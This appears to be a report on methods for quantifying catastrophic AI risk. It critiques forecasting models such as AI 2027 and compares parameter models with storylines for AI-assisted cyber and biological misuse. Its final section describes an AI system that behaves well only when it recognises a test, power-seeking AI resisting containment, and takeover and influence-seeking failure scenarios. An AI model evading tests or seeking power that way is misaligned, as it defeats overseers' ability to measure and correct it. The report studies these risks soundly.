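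Modelling every link between parameters takes a lot of work, because n parameters form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Few experts could put a number on even one of these links, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in the extra numbers can defeat the purpose of adding them. The modeller can instead use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the factors that feed into it, and draw only the links that seem important. But if ten yes-or-no factors feed into one event, its full probability table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows to fill, which is a good reason to keep the number of parameters small.

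An easier check is to ask for all five estimates twice, once supposing that AI turns out more capable than expected and once supposing that it turns out less capable. The reviewer multiplies the estimates within each case and averages the two results. If the average differs greatly from the original answer, the links between the estimates matter.

### One figure for many possible worlds

When parameters are uncertain, modelers must also choose which average to report. Froolow's essay *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022) used Carlsmith's six-premise argument about AI takeover and people's differing estimates for each premise. Froolow simulated many combinations of these estimates instead of multiplying a single best guess for each premise. The headline result was a risk of catastrophe of about 1.6%.

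That figure is a geometric mean of the odds, and the five-step attack shows how much the choice of average matters. Suppose each step has a probability of either 0.5 or 0.1, independently of the others, which gives 32 equally likely combinations. The ordinary average of the attack's overall probability across them is 0.0024, but the geometric mean is 0.00056, less than a quarter of that. Six of the 32 combinations account for 80% of the expected harm.

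This supports Froolow's main point, that a moderate average risk can come from many fairly safe worlds and a few very dangerous ones. If so, finding out which kind of world we live in is very valuable.

The main objection is that a government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the arithmetic mean of the risk, because it has to give full weight to the possibility that the risk is high. When the steps are independent, that mean equals the product of the steps' mean probabilities, however uncertain each one is. Uncertainty about the parameters therefore doesn't by itself reduce the expected risk, and much of the apparent reduction comes from the choice of average.

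The geometric mean also conceals dependence between steps. In the earlier case, where all five steps are easy or all five are hard, it is 0.00056, the same as with independent steps, although the ordinary average is six times higher. A simulation can also lose this dependence if it takes each premise's estimate from a different person, since somebody who finds one premise likely may well find the others likely for the same reason.

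Finally, every simulated world contains the same six premises, so varying the estimates can't reveal a route to catastrophe that avoids one of them. A reviewer who receives a single percentage from such a model should ask for the arithmetic mean, the median, and the share of simulated worlds in which the risk exceeds some unacceptable level.

### A curve that shaped the forecast

*AI 2027* came with a model of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person an hour. The model started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and the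 first doubling took about 4.5 months.

The forecasters gave a weight of roughly 40–45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They drew many of the other parameters at random, thousands of times, and published the resulting spread of dates. The computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, argued that the shape of this curve had a large influence on the result and had little evidence behind it. On this curve, n doublings take

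4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, the total approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value.

The accelerating curve reduced the effect of a large disagreement between two of the forecasters. One thought that a time horizon of 1.5 months would be enough for a superhuman coder. The other, Eli Lifland, required 10 years, which is 80 times as long. With a constant doubling time, the higher threshold would take about 28 months longer to reach. On the accelerating curve, it takes only about 8 months longer, before the model's other adjustments.

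A Reddit user tested the model by reducing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still in mid-2026. The simulations had never varied the starting horizon or the 10% reduction. Even readers who changed the settings could miss this. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, describes setting the curve's probability to almost zero in the code because it looked suspicious, without noticing how strangely it behaved.

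The critique also shows how a reviewer can test a curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also ran the model backwards, which implied that AI research had moved at about 0.6 times its normal speed in 2022 and 1.1 times in 2025, although one of the forecasters believed that AI tools had accelerated progress by only 3–30%.

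### The reply and the later model

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several errors, including a bug that caused the model's poor results for past years, but rejects most of the critique. It defends the curve mainly by arguing that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually be faster than exponential. The group now thinks it should have given such growth more weight.

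It also answers the nanosecond test. Doubling gets easier as AI becomes more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. That seems reasonable, but the code let users change one input without the other. The argument about infinite horizons supports some accelerating curve, but it does little to establish whether each doubling should take 10% or 2% less time than the last, or whether the acceleration starts only with much longer tasks. The AI Futures Project admits that it spent little time comparing different curves before publication.

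Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, along with a few smaller fixes, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's parameters. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then replaced the old model. With Lifland's median parameters, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 on the old accelerating curve to December 2031. The project breaks down this difference of about five years:

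- about two years because AI accelerates research less before coding is fully automated;
- about one year because the new model includes the computing power needed for experiments;
- about one year because it expects slower growth in computing power and staff;
- about one year from other changes to parameter estimates.

Part of the first item was the old model's assumption that software progress never gets harder, which the forecasters had not noticed. Random draws from the old model could not have revealed this assumption, because every draw contained it. The project says that improving the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

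### Ranges that stop too early

The more complex version of the *AI 2027* model included a forecast of when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters took 1.5 as the level of the best human. They assumed scores would eventually level off at 2.0 and found that varying this ceiling from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. titotal pointed out that all these ceilings are above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. A ceiling that low may be implausible, but testing only ceilings above the target could not show whether the assumed ceiling mattered.

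The calculation also had no direct effect on the result. In the simulation, the forecasters entered their own dates for reaching the target, and Lifland said that the fitted curve had only informed those dates. A reviewer should therefore trace each piece of evidence through the model to see whether it affects the final figure.

A reviewer can widen each range until the decision changes, then ask whether the value at that point is really impossible. The reviewer can also list every number in the model that has no range. If the same experts have given ranges before, the reviewer can check how often those ranges contained the true value. An expert whose 90% ranges contained it in only six cases out of ten should give wider ranges.

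### Opponents who stand still

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models describe one likely attack against one assumed set of defences. But attackers and defenders respond to each other during an attack, which may last for weeks, and both sides change their methods from month to month.

In the extortion example, the government could keep the worst case at $864 million by improving defences against the third step, in which criminals lock the victim's files. But criminals who have already reached the files could copy them and threaten to publish them instead. Suppose this costs each victim only $1 million. With 60 groups, 50 attempts each and the stressed values for the first two steps, the harm is 60 × 50 × 0.9 × 0.8 × $1 million = $2.16 billion, the same as the worst case before the government improved defences.

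Defenders also adapt. In the original worst case, criminals cause $540 million of harm every quarter. If victims learned enough to halve the criminals' success rate after each quarter, the yearly total would be about $1.01 billion instead of $2.16 billion. A static model can therefore overestimate harm as well as underestimate it.

A reviewer can find this assumption by asking someone to play the attacker and say what they would do the day after each safeguard appears. The reviewer should also check whether any parameter changes over time or in response to another party's choice. If none does, the model describes a single moment, and its author should say how long the estimates will hold.

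Modellers can add these reactions, but each one requires more parameters and guesses. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Modellers can instead simulate the parties as separate agents or update a simple model often. Workshop participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

### Whether the experts know anything

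Any expert can give a number when asked, but it is harder to tell whether the number is informative. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to calibrate against, and that modellers often ask experts because current tests of AI systems do not measure the quantities that go into a risk model.

The usual way to check a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with flood records. For AI catastrophes there are no outcomes to compare, and the purpose of the model is to help prevent them. Data on less severe events are also poor. Damage estimates for the same kind of cyberattack vary widely between sources, and incident records often omit whether the attackers used AI. As AI becomes a routine part of crime, analysts will find it harder to observe what criminals could do without it, so they will lose the baseline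 for measuring uplift.

Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the baseline risk can be. If a model implied a 20% yearly chance of such an attack without AI, the chance of seeing none in 20 years would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so the baseline would almost certainly be too high. The absence of past attacks is much weaker evidence about the risk with new AI systems.

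Researchers can also test one part of a model. If experts estimate that an AI system raises novices' chance of completing a step from 10% to 30%, a randomised trial can check this by comparing novices with and without the system. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the trial's result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model, because afterwards the estimate is no longer independent of the trial.

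A reviewer can also give two groups of experts the same question with different evidence, for example by telling one group that an AI system solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks and the other that it solves 80%. If both groups give the same estimate, the evidence did not influence it. Using language models in place of experts creates another problem because the models resemble the systems they are assessing. Workshop participants still wanted more research on this option because qualified people are so scarce.

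Adding detail does not solve the problem. Several participants doubted that the available data justify more complex models, and such models can give a false sense of accuracy. Reporting harm as $16.3 million implies that the analyst knows it to within about $100,000. If changing one poorly supported estimate would raise the figure to $50 million, "tens of millions" is more accurate.

### What modellers reply

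Modellers know about most of these problems and respond first with sensitivity analysis, which shows how much each parameter affects the result. Jackson and colleagues also suggest Shapley values, which average each parameter's contribution over every order in which an analyst could add the parameters. If several groups of experts give different estimates but the parameters keep the same order of importance, the model is at least internally consistent. It may still be wrong, because this test also uses only the parameters in the model.

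A stronger reply is to build several models with different structures. Participants in the workshop increasingly agreed that the field needs this. If two models give different results, the modellers can look for the structural assumption that causes the difference. If the models' estimates of harm differ widely but their rankings of three safeguards match, a government can use the ranking. Weather forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted better, but catastrophic AI risk has no past outcomes from which to calculate such weights. It seems better to show the models' results side by side than to publish only their average.

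Using several models helps only to the extent that they really differ. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated when AI would automate coding using three measures: time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The three gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But all three fed into the same larger model, and the same people chose the parameters. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from a simplified version before choosing some of his parameter values.

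Less than three months later, a single new estimate led the group to its 2027 forecast for automated AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR had estimated Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Even if the new forecast proves right, that will not show that the original model's curve was correct, because the forecast relies on different evidence.

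The modellers' best reply is that other people can find their mistakes. Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute, whereas a prediction of ten times more damage would prompt a review if damage did not change. The *AI 2027* case supports them. The model had only about 300 lines of code, and titotal could identify the curve, plot it and show what it did, which nobody could have done with a forecaster's intuition. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

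titotal replies that weak models can make a story look like rigorous research, and that people have made major life decisions because of this one. Both sides recommend plans that would work under very different futures. The AI Futures Project adds that these must include futures in which AI advances very soon.

Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of AI companies to test the assumptions of influential models, which requires access to the evidence behind those assumptions. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind METR's estimate, calling it proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders can recalculate the forecast with a speedup of 1.3 or 3, but they can't check whether 2 was a good estimate. Participants in the 2026 workshop suggested sharing the general findings of risk models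 widely and giving the sensitive details to trusted technical bodies, which could then check such estimates for everyone else.

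## Choosing a method for misuse scenarios

Misuse is easier to put into a parameter model than loss of control, because analysts can look up what attackers did without AI and estimate how AI would change it. The records are much better for some kinds of misuse than for others. Ransomware gangs, which lock an organisation's files and demand payment, strike often enough for analysts to count their attacks, but analysts have no comparable series of AI-assisted epidemics.

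### What an analyst can look up

The attackers in misuse scenarios fall into known groups. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) sorts them with a five-level scale from RAND. The lowest level is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and the highest is the priority operations of the most capable states.

Past incidents show how often attacks happen and how they begin. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. It helped with 337 of them and considered 80 nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, so a model that included only those four would cover most of them.

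The analyst can use these records as a baseline for measuring uplift. Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift: attempts succeed more often, attackers make more attempts, or they target larger and better-defended victims. In the earlier extortion example, 4% of 200 attempts succeeded and the yearly harm was $16 million. If AI raised the success rate to 6% and the number of attempts to 300, there would be 18 successes instead of eight, and the yearly harm would be $36 million, an uplift of $20 million.

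### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues applied their six-step method to nine scenarios, from the diversion of invoice payments by an amateur to the theft of weapon designs by a leading state. Two pairs of scenarios, one on ransomware against companies and one on sabotage of infrastructure, differ mainly in whether the victim is small or large.

The evidence on AI came from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. In October 2025 the best AI systems solved just over half of the Cybench tasks and one in eight of the BountyBench tasks. The team estimated the harm attackers would cause with no useful AI, with the best AI of that time, and with an imagined system that could solve every task.

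Human experts provided the uplift estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten parameters and five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by SaferAI, which led the work. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

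On the scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The two groups disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were much larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

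Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth, and both made visible mistakes. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline for attackers without AI and gave a value for attackers with AI that was only a third as high. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less harm from a more capable AI system than from a weaker one, although they had been told that the stronger system could do everything the weaker one could.

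In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm, and AI that could solve every benchmark task increased it further. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increase, in proportions that varied by scenario. The models produced no clear evidence that AI would help ransomware gangs move from small companies to large ones.

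The largest increase from the AI of October 2025 was in the amateur's invoice fraud, which starts with a deceptive email. Current AI is clearly good at writing such emails, but neither benchmark tests deception, so the models' evidence hardly covers this scenario.

Expected harm fell in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall seems to come from how they stated their uncertainty. Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 2, with a range of 1 to 20. The team's formula for quantities gives a mean of (1 + 8 + 20) / 6 = 4.8. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 2 but lowers the top of the range to 4, the mean falls to 2.2. The harm drops by more than half, even though nobody has claimed that AI makes the attack less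 effective. A reviewer who sees AI reduce a risk should check the ranges before looking for an explanation.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider comparisons within and between the models more useful. In the scenario with human estimates, for instance, using the AI of late 2025 changes which of two middle stages of the attack attackers fail at more often. A company that chose its defences from old incident reports might therefore strengthen the wrong stage. But SaferAI had not yet compared the models with real incidents when it published the post.

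A commenter on the post doubted that all this detail improves the estimate. Experts who estimated a year's damage directly could allow for factors the model leaves out, such as criminals moving into a profitable crime or victims spending more on defence after heavy losses. The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. The commenter answered that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree about the model itself, and the modeller's choice of structure hides that disagreement. This is a good objection, and it would be easy to test. The same nine experts could estimate the total before they see the model, and a large gap between their estimate and the model's would show the team where to look. SaferAI says it wants to try both approaches.

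### How quickly a baseline ages

The team took most of its baseline data from before 2024, when few attackers used AI. In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that barriers to criminals' use of AI, such as high costs and restricted access, were starting to fall. In November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). A parameter that was reasonable in spring could therefore be badly wrong by November.

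The models' structure has lasted better. The agency found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. They were faster, more persistent and could attack on a larger scale at lower cost, mainly because they could combine automated hacking tools with cheap AI models. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC likewise expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks much more than the attackers' goals. An analyst can therefore keep the stages of an existing model and revise its numbers, starting with the number of attempts.

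The nine models may be wrong about the number of attempts per attacker. It was not the largest cause of uplift in any of them, because the simulated experts thought the risk of arrest and a lack of equipment would hold attackers back. Cheap tools that keep attacking without supervision make this look like a poor guess. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a rise in attacks can also come from more attackers.

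Updating the baseline can lead an analyst to count AI's effect twice. Suppose a gang made 10 attempts a year before AI, and AI doubled this to 20. An analyst who takes 20 from the latest reports as the new baseline, then doubles it to allow for AI, gets 40. The analyst can avoid this by keeping the old baseline, labeling it with its date, and using the new reports to check the predicted uplift. If the analyst predicted 20 attempts and the reports show 35, the uplift estimate was too low or something besides AI has changed.

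The agency also hasn't published a number for "a marked rise." Until it does, an analyst could run the model with two, five and ten times as many attempts and see whether the decision changes.

### Biological attacks and other rare events

Biological misuse also has known types of actor and recognisable stages, but almost no recorded large-scale successes. Since 2001, terrorists have produced only crude weapons of mass destruction that killed few people, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*.

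Changes in risk are hard to notice when attacks are rare. If nationally significant cyberattacks in Britain doubled from 80 to 160 a year, the NCSC would see it within months. If the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack rose from 1% to 5%, there would still be a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of ten years without one, so the increase would probably go unnoticed for a decade. Even an attack would be only weak evidence of whether the yearly chance had been 1% or 5%.

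Even the number of people who would try is uncertain. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, which argues that most groups avoid methods that might fail. If so, an analyst who multiplies the number of existing terrorists by their new ability would overestimate the attempts. But an analyst could also underestimate them. In interviews described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram said that it had used AI since 2023 to improve its conventional attacks. None of these uses caused a catastrophe, but they show that a violent group will adopt AI when it makes familiar methods more reliable. A group might also become more willing to try a new weapon if AI made failure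 less likely, so the number of attempts and the chance of success may rise together.

Researchers who estimate biological risk often ask a conditional question instead of predicting the total risk. Murray and colleagues describe work by Righetti (2025) that starts from a hypothetical test result in which the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza rises by 10 percentage points with AI. Righetti then estimates how much this would raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist.

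How much a 10-percentage-point uplift raises the risk depends heavily on the baseline. If 2% of these students could already do the task, an increase to 12% would mean six times as many capable people, whereas an increase from 40% to 50% would mean only a quarter more. Assuming that motives and everything else stay the same, the probability of an epidemic would rise roughly in proportion. A company that reports only the uplift therefore omits the baseline, which a risk model also needs.

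### What a laboratory trial can change

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because the trial measured whether people could do the physical laboratory work.

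A trial result that isn't statistically significant doesn't justify setting the uplift to zero. If, to use invented numbers, 10% of novices succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, a trial with 153 people in two equal groups would find a significant difference only about four times in ten. An analyst who thought "no effect" and "doubling" equally likely before the trial should lower the probability of doubling only from 50% to about 38% after a non-significant result.

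The result applies to one parameter, the chance that a novice with the AI of mid-2025 completes this kind of laboratory work. The success rate of the group without AI provides a measured baseline for the same parameter. The trial provides no evidence about how many people want to cause an epidemic, about the stages of an attack outside the laboratory, or about trained biologists, who might need help with different things. Because AI companies have since released much more capable models, an analyst should enter the trial's result with its date and keep a separate, wider range for current models.

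### Rare cyberattacks

Some cyberattacks are almost as rare as biological ones. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Only a few worms, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, have been very destructive, so the model combines case studies with a small pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters.

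The analysis identifies one scarce skill as the main bottleneck. If AI gave that skill to a quarter of moderately skilled attackers, the extra damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. When the respondents assumed the skill was widely available, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

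With so few respondents, these figures can hardly settle how large the risk is, but AI companies can use them to decide which ability to test for. Although the experts shared an estimate of the danger, they disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce it most.

Misuse scenarios are therefore better divided by how often the events occur than by the technology involved. A ransomware model can use data from thousands of attacks, while a model of a worm that causes $10 billion in damage relies on a few cases and a survey, much like a model of an epidemic.

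### New targets and cascading failures

Uplift is usually a multiplier, so it has no effect on a baseline of zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium plant, which is assumed not to happen today. If the baseline is no attempts a year, the model predicts no attempts with AI either, however capable the AI becomes. To get any other result, the analyst has to choose a number with no data to base it on. A storyline helps because its writer must say who would attack the plant, what they want, what stopped them before and which of those obstacles AI removes. If the writer can't find a believable motive, zero may be the right number.

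A list of stages can also miss what makes an attack new. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign that received the maximum score of 100 on its risk scale, although the attackers used only about as many techniques as a medium-risk group. The campaign stood out because an AI agent linked the stages together. An analyst who estimated each stage separately might have called the campaign ordinary, while a storyline writer who asked who would carry out each next stage would have had to mention the agent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises AI companies to write detailed misuse scenarios, partly to test their safeguards against specific attacks.

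Storylines also help analysts find cascades, in which one failure causes another. Suppose an attack cuts off a region's electricity. The hospitals have generators and enough fuel for three days, but the fuel depot needs electricity for its pumps, and the hospitals order fuel by phone over a network whose batteries last eight hours. A two-day power cut would be expensive, but a four-day one may kill patients on ventilators, so the harm grows much faster than the length of the power cut.

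The nine cyber models express all harm in dollars. This works well for fraud, but an average cost per attack would hide the jump in harm on the third day. Writing out the scenario day by day is an easy way to notice that the fuel supply matters, and an analyst could then add it as a parameter.

### An attack imagined in advance

In a pre-mortem, planners suppose that something has already gone wrong and ask how it happened. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center did this in October 2026 for a hypothetical terrorist attack carried out with AI that caused more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, roughly the thresholds in California's law. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said the group hoped to help prevent such an attack or, failing that, to make the discussion afterwards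 better informed so that another attack would not happen.

The group expects the AI in such an attack to be either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or a closed model with poor safeguards. A closed model's developer controls all access to it and can combine several protections, including monitoring users. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer has far fewer ways to prevent misuse. Casper is more confident about cyberattacks, where recent models have demonstrated their capabilities, than about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research and there has been no major incident.

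Casper said that open models reliably trail closed ones by about six months, and that an open model might match the cyber abilities of mid-2026's leading closed models by around Christmas. That would give more attackers access to those abilities, a change the nine cyber risk models leave out because they assume that every attacker already has full access to the AI. Suppose instead that only 20% of attackers can get past a closed model's safeguards, and that access raises their success rate from 4% to 8%. The average success rate is then 4.8%, and it rises to 8% when an equally capable open model appears. Harm increases by two thirds without any advance in the best AI, and the analyst can prepare for this before the open model comes out.

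Casper also said that "something's eventually going to happen", with credible risks within months or a year or two. He gave no probability, and his prediction that something will "eventually" happen can't be proven wrong because it has no deadline.

### How governments might respond

In ten sessions of RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts considered how to respond to a pandemic that began with the accidental release of a virus made with AI. In the scenario, several states and other groups were also racing to obtain similar weapons. A parameter model that counts only deliberate attacks would miss a pandemic that started this way, even though people trying to build a weapon can cause a disaster without deciding to use it.

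Shenk and colleagues report that participants' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely. The recommendations also depended on participants' views about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, at what point to retaliate or threaten to, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. That seems sensible, because a system that detects an outbreak early is useful whether a terrorist, a state or an accident caused it.

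Like RAND's other exercises, these sessions took the crisis as given, but they show where a government would get stuck. A parameter model could estimate how many lives two weeks of extra warning would save, but it would not show that officials might spend those weeks arguing over whether to restrict AI models.

Acting on a false misuse storyline can be disastrous. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq on the assumption that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. The storyline had an actor, a motive and a weapon, but it was false. Homeland Security News Wire puts the deaths from the invasion and the civil war that followed at some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. Estimating the likelihood of each step would not have been enough if officials had based their estimates on the same bad sources. They also needed independent evidence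 that the weapons existed.

### Which questions each method answers

For frequent crimes such as fraud and ransomware, analysts should start with a parameter model. They can use it to estimate how much harm a more capable AI system would add over the next year, to choose which stage of an attack to defend, and to judge whether the added harm would come from more attackers or better attacks. Current models are more convincing for the last two uses than for the first. Analysts should revise them every few months, and sooner if a capable open-weight AI model is released.

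For rare attacks with mass casualties, a parameter model is best for answering conditional questions, such as how much the risk would rise if novices became twice as likely to complete the laboratory work, or how many attempts a year it would take to reach a 1% chance of an epidemic. The answers can help a company decide what to test and when to add safeguards. A single figure for the total yearly risk is much less trustworthy because there are too few events to check it against.

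A storyline is the better method for finding targets nobody has attacked before, tracing how one failure leads to another, and working out who has to decide what during a crisis. It can't settle whether a government should spend its next $100 million on hospital generators or disease surveillance, because that choice requires at least a rough estimate of how often each would be needed and how much harm it would prevent.

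## Choosing a method for loss-of-control scenarios

Loss of control can't happen without AI, so analysts have no baseline like the one they use for extortion. They have no completed catastrophe to study and no agreed list of stages. The system they are modelling may also change its behaviour when they add a safeguard.

### What analysts cannot look up

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) argues that every stage of quantitative modelling breaks down for loss of control. Cyberattack analysts can use a standard catalogue of techniques to divide an attack into steps, then draw on decades of reports about attackers. No such catalogue exists for loss of control. There have also been no past catastrophes to study, and tests of what AI systems tend to do, as opposed to what they can do, are too immature to make up for the missing data.

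Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. Some researchers reserve the term for a permanent loss of human oversight, which has never happened. Others include temporary departures from what the developers intended, which happened many times in 2026 alone. Two analysts can therefore agree about everything AI systems have done so far and still give very different probabilities of loss of control.

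Carlucci and colleagues define a company as having lost control when its staff can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes that AI makes to its systems in time to prevent serious harm. The time limit makes this definition easier to model, because a company can measure how long its staff take to do these things.

A system that reacts to safeguards poses a different problem. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI system that seeks power might work against the people trying to contain it. An engineer measuring how often a valve sticks can assume that it works the same way whether or not it is being inspected, but an AI system might behave better during inspections.

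Suppose an AI system breaks its rules in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will see it break the rules in 2% of tests. If the next version recognised 98% of tests but broke the rules just as often in real tasks, the measured rate would fall to 0.2%, and testers would wrongly report a tenfold improvement.

### Whether this favours storylines

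A lack of data doesn't make storylines more reliable. A storyline writer checks each step by asking what the actors want. This works reasonably well for a company that fears lawsuits, but with an AI system the writer has to guess at goals that even its developers may not know. Giving the system one coherent plan makes the story easier to follow, but that plan may have less evidence behind it than any other part of the story.

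Storylines have an advantage when experts disagree about what would happen rather than how often. A writer can describe in a paragraph a system that behaves well until nobody is watching, while a modeller needs one parameter for how well the system detects tests and another for how its behaviour then changes, and has little data on either. A storyline can also follow a process that has no clear triggering event. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees and event trees partly because these methods assume such an event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

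The missing data therefore weaken both methods, but especially parameter models. A storyline is the better place to start because its author has to say which kind of loss of control they mean. However, the storyline is not evidence that this kind is likely.

### Sudden and gradual stories

In the best-known story, one AI system quickly becomes far more capable than people, perhaps by improving its own design, and takes power before anyone can respond. The argument combines the ideas that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal and that more power helps with almost any goal. Chin notes that people who make this argument usually present takeover as the default result of building such a system and rarely spell out the physical steps.

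The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told two slower stories in *What failure looks like* (2019). In one, AI systems become very good at reaching targets that people can measure, while much of what people care about remains hard to measure. Police forces reduce reported crime rather than actual crime, and companies raise profits without making anything more useful. People gradually lose the ability to steer society, though each system does what its owners trained it to do. In the other, training favours systems that seek influence, because this helps them score well. They behave well until a war or another shock makes many of them fail at once, and people can't recover.

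*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any AI system seeking power. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI can fill more of these roles at lower cost, governments and companies need people less, and people lose influence even if every AI system obeys its owner.

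| | Sudden takeover | Christiano: missed targets | Christiano: influence-seeking | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must an AI system seek power? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Systems involved | One | Many | Many | Many |
| Pace | Fast | Slow | Slow, then a sudden collapse | Slow |
| Why people don't stop it | The system is too capable | The measurements look good | Too many systems fail together | Those who hold back lose to competitors |

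These stories are hard to combine in a single tree with four branches because the branches need different parameters. If no AI system ever seeks power, the chance of a sudden takeover is zero, but gradual disempowerment can continue unaffected. A takeover model has to represent a contest that might last days, while a model of gradual disempowerment has to represent quantities that change slowly. For example, if people's share of the income a government taxes fell by 5% a year, it would halve in about 14 years (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). An event tree would miss this decline because no step failed in any of those years.

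The branches also affect one another. A society that relies on AI to run its power grid and courts would find a takeover harder to resist. Using AI systems to police other AI systems might prevent a takeover, but it would also increase that reliance. Anyone building a single model of the branches would have to weigh the benefit in one against a harm in another that might appear decades later.

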